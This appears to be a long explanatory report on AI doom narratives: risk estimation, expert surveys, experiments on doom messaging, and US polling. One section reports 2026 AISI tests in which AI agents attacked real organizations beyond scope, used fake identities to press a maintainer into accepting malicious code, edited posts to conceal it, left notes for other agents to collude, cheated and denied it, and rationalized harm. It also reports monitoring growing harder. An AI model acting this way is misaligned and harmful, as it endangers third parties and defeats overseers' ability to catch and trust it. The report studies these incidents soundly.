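None of these people holds an extreme view about any single step, but their answers range from about one in 330 to one in four, a more than eightyfold difference.

Progress in AI is evidence mainly about the first two steps. If all three people became certain of both, their totals would rise to 1, 7.5 and 28 percent. The first person's estimate would more than triple and the third's would barely change, but the third would still be 28 times the first. Their remaining disagreement is about steps 3 to 5, where there is much less to observe.

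The method has biases of its own. People seldom give a step a probability of 99 percent, so each extra step tends to lower the final estimate. Splitting step 5 into three could lower it without any new evidence about AI. The six steps also describe only one route to catastrophe and leave out others, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pandemic. The calculation is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for settling who is right.

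### What the tests of 2026 found

At the start of 2026 the evidence for step 4 was thin. *Institutional AI* (January 2026) cites a systematic review that found strong evidence of "specification gaming", in which a system follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose, as the agent with the bucket did. The reviewers found no clear case of full, intentional power-seeking, and thought this was probably because systems were not yet sophisticated enough. That may be right, but if it is, the lack of cases doesn't test the theory.

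In July, models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached real systems outside their tests. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* lists reports that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and that Anthropic's Claude hacked three companies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, then had its own incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes it as one of several across the sector in which agents under test did things their operators had not intended.

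AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network, across seven models. AISI staff had deliberately switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking and left the internet open. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organizations, or otherwise beyond the scope of the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected, or about one in five.

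In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless, but a maintainer refused the code. Another agent left messages offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI shut everything down within about an hour of noticing. It found no resulting real-world harm, but writes that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented the agents from succeeding.

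The agents were pursuing a task that people had set, and nobody had told them to avoid real people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led an agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise the intended way, but other agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed. AISI stresses that no agent broke out of its secure environment, since the testers had provided the internet connection, and that it isn't clear when the agents understood that their targets were real.

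In Thorstad's terms, the incident is good evidence for Goal Pursuit, the weaker claim that agents will seek things that help them reach their goals. The agents acquired accounts, false identities and collaborators because these were useful. Nobody saw them pursue power beyond the exercise or try to keep it afterwards, so the incident gives little direct support to the catastrophic version of the claim.

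AISI researchers later replayed the situation in simulations to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in its written reasoning, the model often described its targets as simulated and justified this with invalid arguments. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar but weaker results in models from other companies. These findings weaken Thorstad's appeal to language models' moral understanding, but they concern overstepping limits in a hacking exercise, which is far from planning to disempower anyone.

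The problem isn't confined to one model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models AISI tested for cheating on hacking tasks did cheat, and most would not admit it when asked. *Updates on AISI's work* lists a September finding that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Other results are more reassuring. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory would sabotage safety research, and confirmed no instance of it. But those models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is much less capable than the ones in the July incident.

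Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested and newer models less aggressive, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If power-seeking simply grew with ability, the newer, stronger models should have behaved worse. In November Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from its new Claude Mythos 5.2 as low.

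But Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer models improved. Better training may explain it, or the models may have known they were being tested. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't. Anthropic's low rating applies to the model it has built and doesn't predict what a far more capable one would do.

AISI writes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers can't yet promise their agents will do only what they were meant to do. Developers therefore often use a second AI model to monitor an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in December that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. The result doesn't show whether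 any system has a dangerous plan to hide. But it makes a moderate estimate of doom harder to lower, because such an estimate often relies on people catching small failures before large ones. Reassuring test results will also be weaker evidence of safety.

The evidence about ability is much clearer. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, rates models by their "time horizon". A model with a one-hour time horizon completes half the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and it has grown quickly since. AISI uses a similar measure for hacking tasks and has found that the length doubles every few months, and that the doubling is getting faster. This supports step 1 but isn't evidence for or against the other steps. A system that can work alone for longer is more dangerous if it is misaligned, but its time horizon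 doesn't show whether it is misaligned.

The accident investigator would probably treat what happened in July as a near miss. She would want tighter limits on what agents can reach and people checking what they do, and she would worry about the same behavior in a system ten times as capable. She could arrive at the idea of losing control of such a system without having read Yudkowsky. To get from there to extinction, she would also have to assume that the failure became global and that nobody could reverse it. The reports would not give her grounds to put the risk of extinction at 95 percent or to dismiss it.

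### What AI researchers believe

People who build AI may know things that test reports leave out, so both sides cite surveys of them. The 5 percent median that Bengio cites comes from a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. About 15 percent of those contacted responded. In one question, Grace's team asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study that adapted the question, reports the 5 percent median and a mean of 16.2 percent for the 1,321 researchers who answered the original. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high figures.

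The wording of the question made a large difference. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers about catastrophe caused by humans' inability to control AI, and their median answer was 10 percent. But that is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Another version asked only about the next hundred years, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives its mean answer as 14.4 percent. The share of researchers who saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 37.8 to 51.4 percent, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). All the versions also combined extinction with permanent loss of power.

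Survey results also depend on who chooses to answer. A survey about the future of AI will exaggerate the field's concern if people who worry about AI are more likely to respond, and understate it if they are less likely to because they have more urgent work. This effect can be large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a public Harvard event on existential risk gave a median answer between 40 and 60 percent before it began, about ten times the researchers' figure. The audience had chosen to come, but the organizers had also changed the question slightly, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the two surveys.

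The choice of experts matters for the same reason. In one of the early surveys, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom approached several distinct groups. These included people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, many of them critical of claims that progress would be easy, and members of a Greek professional association that admitted only published AI researchers. The groups differed in their theoretical leanings and in how many members replied. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the experts least familiar with AI safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Believers can take this to mean that learning the arguments makes people worry, while critics can reply that people who already worry are the ones who read them.

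Newer surveys suggest that concern is widespread. In a survey reported in November 2026, more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This is a view about policy rather than an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The survey of 1,580 researchers that Alexander cites also found widespread concern.

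*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an attempt to ask 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 survey question. Their answers add little evidence because the models learned from human writing, which includes the doom narrative, the replies to it and very likely the 2023 survey itself.

Some prominent researchers have gone further in public. In September an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 percent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Paul Christiano said there was a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss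 of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). By contrast, *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists an estimate of less than 0.01 percent for Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

The surveys are strong evidence that more than a small movement takes the risk seriously. They give little support to any particular number, though, because the median doubles when the question gets narrower.

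### Whether the evidence is independent

Critics can object that much of this evidence comes from people who already believed AI was dangerous. Someone who expects AI to deceive people will design tests for deception, and is more likely to find it than someone who never looks. AISI acknowledges that its own choices helped cause the July incident. A difficult task, an open internet connection and disabled safeguards are more likely to produce bad behavior than ordinary office work. Companies also have commercial interests. Anthropic benefits from a low risk rating for a model it sells, and Constellation Research lists a headline about whether Anthropic's account of Claude hacking three companies was a "real worry or marketing".

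Government testing removes the commercial interest but does less to remove shared beliefs, because few people outside the field know how to run such tests. AISI coordinated an international scientific report on AI safety that Bengio chaired, and the US government's institute made Christiano its head of AI safety in 2024. AISI staff presented their May report on monitoring, *Loss of Oversight* (2026), on LessWrong and used the post to recruit. Jordan Taylor, the report's lead author, also led the December study that found monitoring was getting harder. These ties don't make the December findings wrong, but they make the findings less independent of the movement than the government's name suggests.

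Other parts of the record depend much less on anyone's beliefs. AISI discovered its incident because security software flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, rather than because a researcher was looking for signs of takeover. GitHub, which hosted the software project, confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. The maintainer who refused the malicious code was a bystander. The institute also publishes results that weaken the case for alarm, such as finding no confirmed sabotage.

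The events are therefore well established. Shared beliefs have more influence over which tests people run and how they extrapolate from the results. Skeptics could reduce that influence by designing their own tests. For example, drawing on Thorstad's distinction, they could give a model a task that needs only modest resources, offer it far more power than it needs, and record how often it takes the excess.

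## What doom messages do to people in experiments

Researchers have tested the effect of doom narratives by giving people headlines, articles or a talk about AI catastrophe. Most then asked how likely or how serious a catastrophe would be. Few asked whether people felt afraid, although the complaint about doom narratives is that they frighten the public. Risk researchers have a standard way of measuring something close to fear, which they call dread.

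### How researchers measure dread

The method goes back to psychologists' work in the 1970s, and *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) is the best-known account of it. Researchers ask people to rate a list of hazards on several scales, such as whether those exposed to the hazard can control it, whether it kills one person at a time or many at once, whether people can think about it calmly, and how well science understands it. The researchers then average the ratings, so that each hazard has one score on each scale.

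Many of these scores rise and fall together. A hazard that people consider fatal is usually also one they consider terrifying. Researchers use this overlap to replace the original scales with a few weighted sums. With nine scales, a hazard's score on the first sum is

D = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

The x's are the hazard's average ratings. A statistical program calculates the weights, the w's, that spread the hazards as widely as possible on D, then does the same for a second sum that is uncorrelated with the first. In the classic studies, the first sum, which researchers called dread, gave most weight to fatality, catastrophic potential and lack of control. The second, which they called unknown risk, gave most weight to whether a hazard was new, hard to observe and poorly understood. People in the early studies rated nuclear power at or near the worst end of every scale. They rated X-rays,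 which also involve radiation, as more familiar and less dreadful.

*Apocalypse now or later* (2024), a study of how people perceive the risk of nuclear war, notes that dread was the main predictor of how risky people found a hazard overall. A high dread score isn't a mistake, and it doesn't include probability. Extinction caused by a superintelligence would be fatal, catastrophic, involuntary and beyond anyone's control, so someone who understood the scenario perfectly would give it nearly the highest possible dread score, even if she was sure it would never happen.

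*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) presents the Basel Risk Norms, a set of such ratings from more than 2,300 people on 1,004 possible sources of risk, including AI. The sum that resembles dread correlated at 0.82 with how risky people considered each item. The researchers finished collecting the ratings in October 2022, weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so the figures for AI predate most people's first conversation with a chatbot.

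In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to rate seven digital hazards. On a seven-point scale, generative AI averaged 4.39 for dread, less than malware (4.73) and about the same as password theft (4.47). It averaged 4.50 for unknown risk, almost a point more than any other hazard. But it averaged 3.94 for overall risk, compared with more than 6 for malware, phishing and the two kinds of online theft in the survey.

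The workers therefore found AI more strange than dangerous. Those who dreaded it more also tended to consider it riskier (a correlation of 0.47), while those who found it less familiar did not (−0.05). The questionnaire defined generative AI as tools such as ChatGPT and DALL·E, so the ratings are evidence of how Italian workers saw those tools in April 2025 but can't show how much the same people would dread a superintelligence. An IT company that employs one of the authors paid for the study.

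Researchers have also found weaker support for the dimensions of dread and unknown risk than the classic studies suggested. Sokolowska and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, asked 382 people to rate 24 activities and technologies, including new ones. They found the two dimensions in the averaged answers, but only modest support for them in individuals' answers. Hussain and his co-authors found that their second sum explained only slightly more of the variation than the third, fourth or fifth.

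*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) compared Americans' views of Covid-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Fatality, catastrophe and terror grouped together for all four topics, but for two of them, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third dimension. This matters for AI because doom narratives are often about losing control. A message might convince people that nobody will be able to control AI without making them more terrified of it, and a single dread score could hide the difference.

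### What headlines about extinction changed

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the largest experiments on doom messages. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online studies with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody could take part twice, and Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

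Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

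The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the average rose by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 people in every hundred moving up one point while the rest stayed the same. When Hoes and Gilardi gave the June participants a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31, which is smaller relative to the scale and could easily be due to chance.

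The effect on capability is therefore real but modest. It is also hard to interpret, because participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem. Someone who thinks AI could wipe out humanity but almost certainly won't might give a high or a low answer. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this ambiguity after the first study and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened.

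On average, participants in the June study rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi take this as a sign that people have a balanced view of AI. It may reflect the scale more than people's views, because someone who gives widespread misinformation an 8 can give human extinction only two points more, even if they think extinction is a million times worse. If so, a scale of this kind would also miss much of how a doom message might change people's sense of the stakes.

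### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Hoes and Gilardi designed their studies mainly to test the distraction hypothesis. Critics usually apply it to politicians and companies, but it also implies that individuals who have just read about extinction should care less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines on ratings of these immediate harms. The adjusted P value is the probability of a result at least this large arising by chance, corrected for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so without a correction they could expect three or four false positives at the usual 5 percent threshold.

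| Rating of immediate harms | Study (2024) | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

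Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction from what the distraction hypothesis predicts, and the only one that clearly passes the threshold is an increase. Reading about extinction may have made people slightly more worried about AI in general.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, which just misses the threshold after correction. A fall is what we would expect if doom messages distract people from other risks, since biased software may well seem less important to someone who has just read about the end of the world. But when Hoes and Gilardi tested this again in June with a larger American sample, they found a small rise. The June figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so they are hard to reconcile with a true fall of 0.42, though not with a very small one. Differences between the studies might also matter. Half of the May participants were British,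 and each May participant rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of risk, while the June participants rated all of them.

The results are strong evidence that doom messages don't greatly reduce the concern people express about present harms. Participants consistently considered the immediate harms more likely than the existential ones. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that people can discuss distant dangers without necessarily becoming less alert to present ones.

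The hypothesis could still be true in a way that these ratings don't capture. Critics worry about scarce things such as newspaper space, research money and legislators' time. A survey participant can give every danger a high rating, but an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to leave something else off.

### Fearful, hopeful and everyday warnings

A master's student at Oxford came closer to measuring fear itself. They randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about AI catastrophe, or none. All three articles said that powerful AI might cause a disaster through misuse or loss of control. One focused only on the danger, another emphasized promising work on reducing it, and the third moved from fear to hope. Participants then reported what they had felt while reading.

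The fearful article raised estimates of existential risk the most. Nine percent of its readers gave the risk the highest score, 7 out of 7, compared with 2 percent of the control group. It also reduced the share giving the lowest score to a third of the control group's. But readers found it less credible than the other articles, which limited its effect.

More fear didn't always produce more support for action. The fearful article raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles raised support for a federal AI regulator by similar amounts, but average support was highest among readers of the hopeful one, apparently because they were more likely to believe that regulation would work. Campaigners may therefore need to persuade people that a policy would help, as well as that the danger is real.

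The student admitted testing too many things without firm hypotheses. Lightspeed Grants, which funds projects on existential risk, helped pay for the work. The evidence that fear changed people's minds is also weaker than the evidence that the articles did, because the student could randomly assign the articles but not the fear. People who reported more fear also saw more risk. Fear might have raised their estimates, or finding the argument convincing might have made them afraid.

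Articles about everyday harms can also change opinions. In May 2024 another team of American researchers gave about 1,700 people either a positive or a negative mock news article about AI, each roughly 400 words long. About 1,300 others read only a definition of AI. Both articles covered the same topics, including jobs, health care and education. The negative one's warnings included that students might no longer learn to write. Compared with the definition, it lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, twice as much as the positive article raised them. It also lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21.

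An earlier experiment suggests that the length of a message matters. After reading one sentence saying that AI would disrupt lives and might end humanity, 55 percent of people supported developing AI, compared with 58 percent of those who hadn't read it. Together, the experiments show that a message can turn people against AI without mentioning extinction, but they used different questions and samples, so they can't show whether extinction is more or less frightening than unemployment.

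Describing individual victims may raise more concern about AI than citing large numbers. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a story about harm from AI. Every story made readers more concerned, but stories about identifiable victims had a larger effect than stories built on statistics, and readers also rated them as more vivid. Campaigners who warn that AI could kill all eight billion people have no identifiable victims to describe.

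### Doomsday articles and humanlike language

Some critics blame fear of AI more on the words used to describe it than on stories about it. They think that people who read that a system "thinks" or "decides" will imagine a mind that could turn against them. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) review the literature on such language and argue that descriptions of AI systems influence how people understand them and what roles people let them play.

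Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the idea on 815 Americans, who answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. Some read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read the same passage rewritten to say that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Other participants read about systems that recommend films and products, described in either humanlike or plain terms.

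The wording made almost no difference. When Hou and her co-authors combined the results for the two kinds of system, the evidence favored no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control and views on AI's effect on society. They caution that small effects could still build up over years of reading.

Hou and her co-authors also gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI, mainly to check that one reading session could change anyone's views. Afterwards, people had a less favorable view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe. The answers on safety testing were about 37 times as probable if the packet had changed people's views as if it had not (a Bayes factor of about 37). For the answers on AI's effect on society, the Bayes factor was about 147,000.

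More surprisingly, the evidence was inconclusive on whether the articles made people believe in loss of control, the central idea of most doom narratives. With only 97 readers, Hou and her co-authors could easily have missed a modest effect. They also asked different questions about control and safety testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so the questions could explain some of the change in confidence about testing.

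Readers of the Doomsday packet also described a chatbot in more humanlike terms, though the reported Bayes factor of about 2.7 usually counts as weak evidence. Alarming content may therefore encourage humanlike descriptions more than those descriptions cause alarm, in which case the critics have the order partly reversed.

What an article says about AI seems to matter more than whether its verbs suit a person or a machine. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) is consistent with this. Before the test, some participants described AI as a sentient, autonomous being. The two most effective definitions shifted people's attention away from that idea and toward the fact that AI detects patterns in data. Those definitions explained how AI works, which goes further than replacing one verb with another.

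### A persuasive evening at Harvard

A live speaker can affect people more than a headline can. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a March 2026 event at Harvard where Nate Soares, MIRI's president, presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier systems. Soares and Kestin wrote up the results together, so Soares helped assess his own persuasiveness.

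Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed a survey both before and after. They chose one of seven probability ranges for extinction or a similar loss of human power, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50 to 70 percent. This makes the change look bigger than it was, because with such wide ranges, a few people crossing a boundary can move the median by 20 points. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times.

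People who knew little about the subject changed their minds the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This pattern is consistent with newcomers learning a good argument that the others had already heard, but also with a skilled speaker persuading people who didn't know the replies.

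The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimates rose from 17 to 28 percent after an hour on the subject. This is surprising because the danger has no precedent, though hearing objections and answers may reasonably make people surer of what they think.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with "everyone dies" in its title, and it was already far more worried than most AI researchers. Forty people answered only the first survey, so we don't know whether the talk persuaded them. Those who stayed may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although they answered anonymously. No comparison group heard a different talk. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, an earlier study of Americans and Dutch people, has the same weakness, because everyone received the same material and answered questions before and after it. People who notice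 that a question is being repeated can often guess how the researcher hopes their answer will change.

### Persuading people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that existential risk was the least effective of six themes campaigners might use to warn people about AI. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each of 1,063 Americans saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

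Trippenbach and his co-authors write that leading experts and logical analysis support the concern about extinction. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilize the public on AI risk, one for the campaign agency Blue State, and one for the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They want a message that will lead to regulation, and they recommend talking about jobs and children. Soares rejects similar advice as dishonest.

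They suggest that messages about extinction do badly because people tend to push away reminders of their own death, underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling, and engage more easily with dangers that resemble their own experience, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Trippenbach and his co-authors acknowledge that the 1983 television film *The Day After* moved the public with a story of nuclear war, but say that its viewers had grown up with pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the Second World War. They concede that warnings of mortal danger worked on people like themselves, but suspect that the AI safety community is unusual in this respect.

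The survey didn't test any of these explanations. Its method shows only how compelling each message was compared with the others, so even the lowest-ranked message may be persuasive. The scores also depend on how well the team wrote each message. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality, pulled down the average for the whole mental-health theme. Participants only picked the words they found compelling, so the survey doesn't show whether any message would lead them to act, for example by calling a legislator.

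Other experimenters have also learned more about opinions than actions. The Oxford student found that the fearful and hopeful articles both made people say they were more likely to read about AI risk and discuss it, but the effects were small, and the student did not check whether people later did either. Hoes and Gilardi gave some participants the chance to sign a petition, though their article focuses on the ratings.

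These results fit together if estimating a danger, fearing it and acting on it are partly separate. A person can hear Soares speak, raise her estimate of extinction from 50 to 70 percent, and sleep as well as before. She may see nothing she could do about it. Another person may think extinction very unlikely but join a campaign because a chatbot harmed his daughter. Doom messages have quite reliably raised people's estimates of the danger or lowered their opinion of AI. The evidence that they make people afraid is thinner and comes mainly from one student's experiment. There is hardly any evidence that they make people act.

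### What a single exposure leaves out

In nearly all of these experiments, people gave their final answers soon after reading or listening. Hou's participants took 38 minutes on average to finish the whole task, and the Harvard audience answered the same evening. Someone who considers AI more dangerous just after reading five headlines may forget them within days. Researchers would have to question the same people again weeks later to learn whether the effect lasts.

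The experiments also can't recreate a public that has never heard the doom narrative. By 2024, the people in Hoes and Gilardi's control group had lived through a year of prominent warnings and decades of films about killer machines, so the experiment measured only what five more headlines added. If people had already absorbed the message, those headlines might have little effect even if the narrative as a whole had a large one.

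Repetition could also produce effects that a single reading cannot. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) asked why the public sometimes becomes very worried about a danger that technical experts consider minor. They argued that hazards interact with psychological, social and cultural processes that can strengthen or weaken the public's response. A person may ignore a headline about extinction until a friend mentions it, a politician repeats it and a chatbot does something strange at work. An experiment in which people read a set of headlines alone at a computer leaves out most of these influences. Social processes could also weaken the effect, because outside the laboratory people hear replies and jokes along with the warnings.

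None of the researchers measured whether the added concern was excessive, since that depends on how dangerous AI really is. An experiment could come closer to testing this by varying the strength of the evidence as well as the level of alarm. For example, two groups could read the same frightening story, backed by a strong test result for one group and a weak result for the other. If both groups became equally worried, the story would be raising their concern regardless of the evidence, as critics of the narrative suspect.

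The participants were mostly paid volunteers on survey websites, and none of the experiments concentrated on legislators, officials or their advisers. A shift of a quarter of a point among thousands of volunteers may not change any law, but a single minister who takes a warning seriously can set up an institute or call a summit. Officials could also be harder or easier to persuade than survey participants. They can ask experts to check a claim, they hear from lobbyists and campaigners for years, and some of them will be blamed if they ignore a warning that turns out to be true.

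## How public fear has changed, and what moved it

Pollsters have been asking Americans about AI and human extinction since the spring of 2023. Polls can pick up slow effects that a single experiment misses, but if fear rises, they don't show what caused it. Pollsters have also asked about the danger in very different ways, so anyone who compares 2023 and 2026 figures without checking the wording can easily mistake a change in the question for a rise in fear.

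### One question asked for three years

The best series of polls on extinction comes from the polling company YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) surveyed 20,810 adults on April 3, 2023, shortly after the pause letter, and the company repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs, a trade website, reported the late 2024 result, and the later figures come from YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026).

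| Date of poll | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| November 2023 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | 37% |
| June 2025 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

Concern fell by ten points by the end of 2024 and had risen nearly all the way back by April 2026. The smaller polls, of about 1,100 people, have a margin of error of about four points, so chance probably doesn't explain either the fall or the recovery. The one-point gap between the first and last polls is too small to show a real change.

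This doesn't fit well with the idea that doom stories have steadily made the public more afraid. In those three years Hinton left Google, the Center for AI Safety published its statement, and Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, yet about as many people were concerned at the end as at the beginning. However, the series has no figure from before the pause letter. The first burst of publicity may already have raised concern by April 2023, and concern may have fallen in 2024 because the publicity faded.

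The poll's design could also have affected the first result, since the question about extinction came last of three. But YouGov asked it again later that month in a poll that covered other possible causes of extinction, and nearly half of Americans were again concerned. At least four of the other causes concerned more people than AI did.

For a while the fall seemed to fit the prediction by Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley that people lose their fear of a technology as they get used to it. Then concern rose again. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that Americans were using AI more while their views of it grew more negative. People who felt well informed seemed no calmer. In the late-2024 poll, 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36 percent of all respondents.

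### The general mood

Pollsters have been asking about AI in general for longer. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. According to Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), 37 percent were more concerned in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. That share rose to 52 percent in 2023 and stayed between 50 and 52 percent through the latest survey in June 2026. The share who were more excited fell from 18 to 9 percent.

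Nearly all of the change therefore happened between two polls. Over that period, millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time, and warnings of extinction reached the front pages. Pew's figures can't separate the effects of these two events, but they suggest that whatever raised concern in 2023 either stopped raising it or had already persuaded everyone it could.

In YouGov's polling on a similar subject, the share of Americans expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025, while Pew's figure hardly changed between its surveys of August 2024 and June 2025. One possible reason is that people who are already more concerned than excited give Pew the same answer even if their concern grows. By April 2026 YouGov's figure was 46 percent, so this rise had also stopped. Gallup (2026) found in its annual survey with Bentley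 University that Americans' attitudes toward AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults.

Most of these polls are American, and people elsewhere are often more positive about AI. Gallup polled 37 countries and found more adults with positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of them (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). A warning about human extinction applies equally to every country, so something else must explain why Americans are among the most negative.

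### "Likely", "concerned" and "top issue"

Polls about extinction have produced figures from 4 percent to 73 percent. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization with roots in effective altruism, surveyed 2,444 American adults in April 2023, partly to check YouGov's results. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026. In September, Politico polled more than 2,000 adults, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), and Quinnipiac ran a second AI survey, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

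| What people said | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI is the most likely cause of human extinction | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 4% |
| AI is among their two top issues | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 6% |
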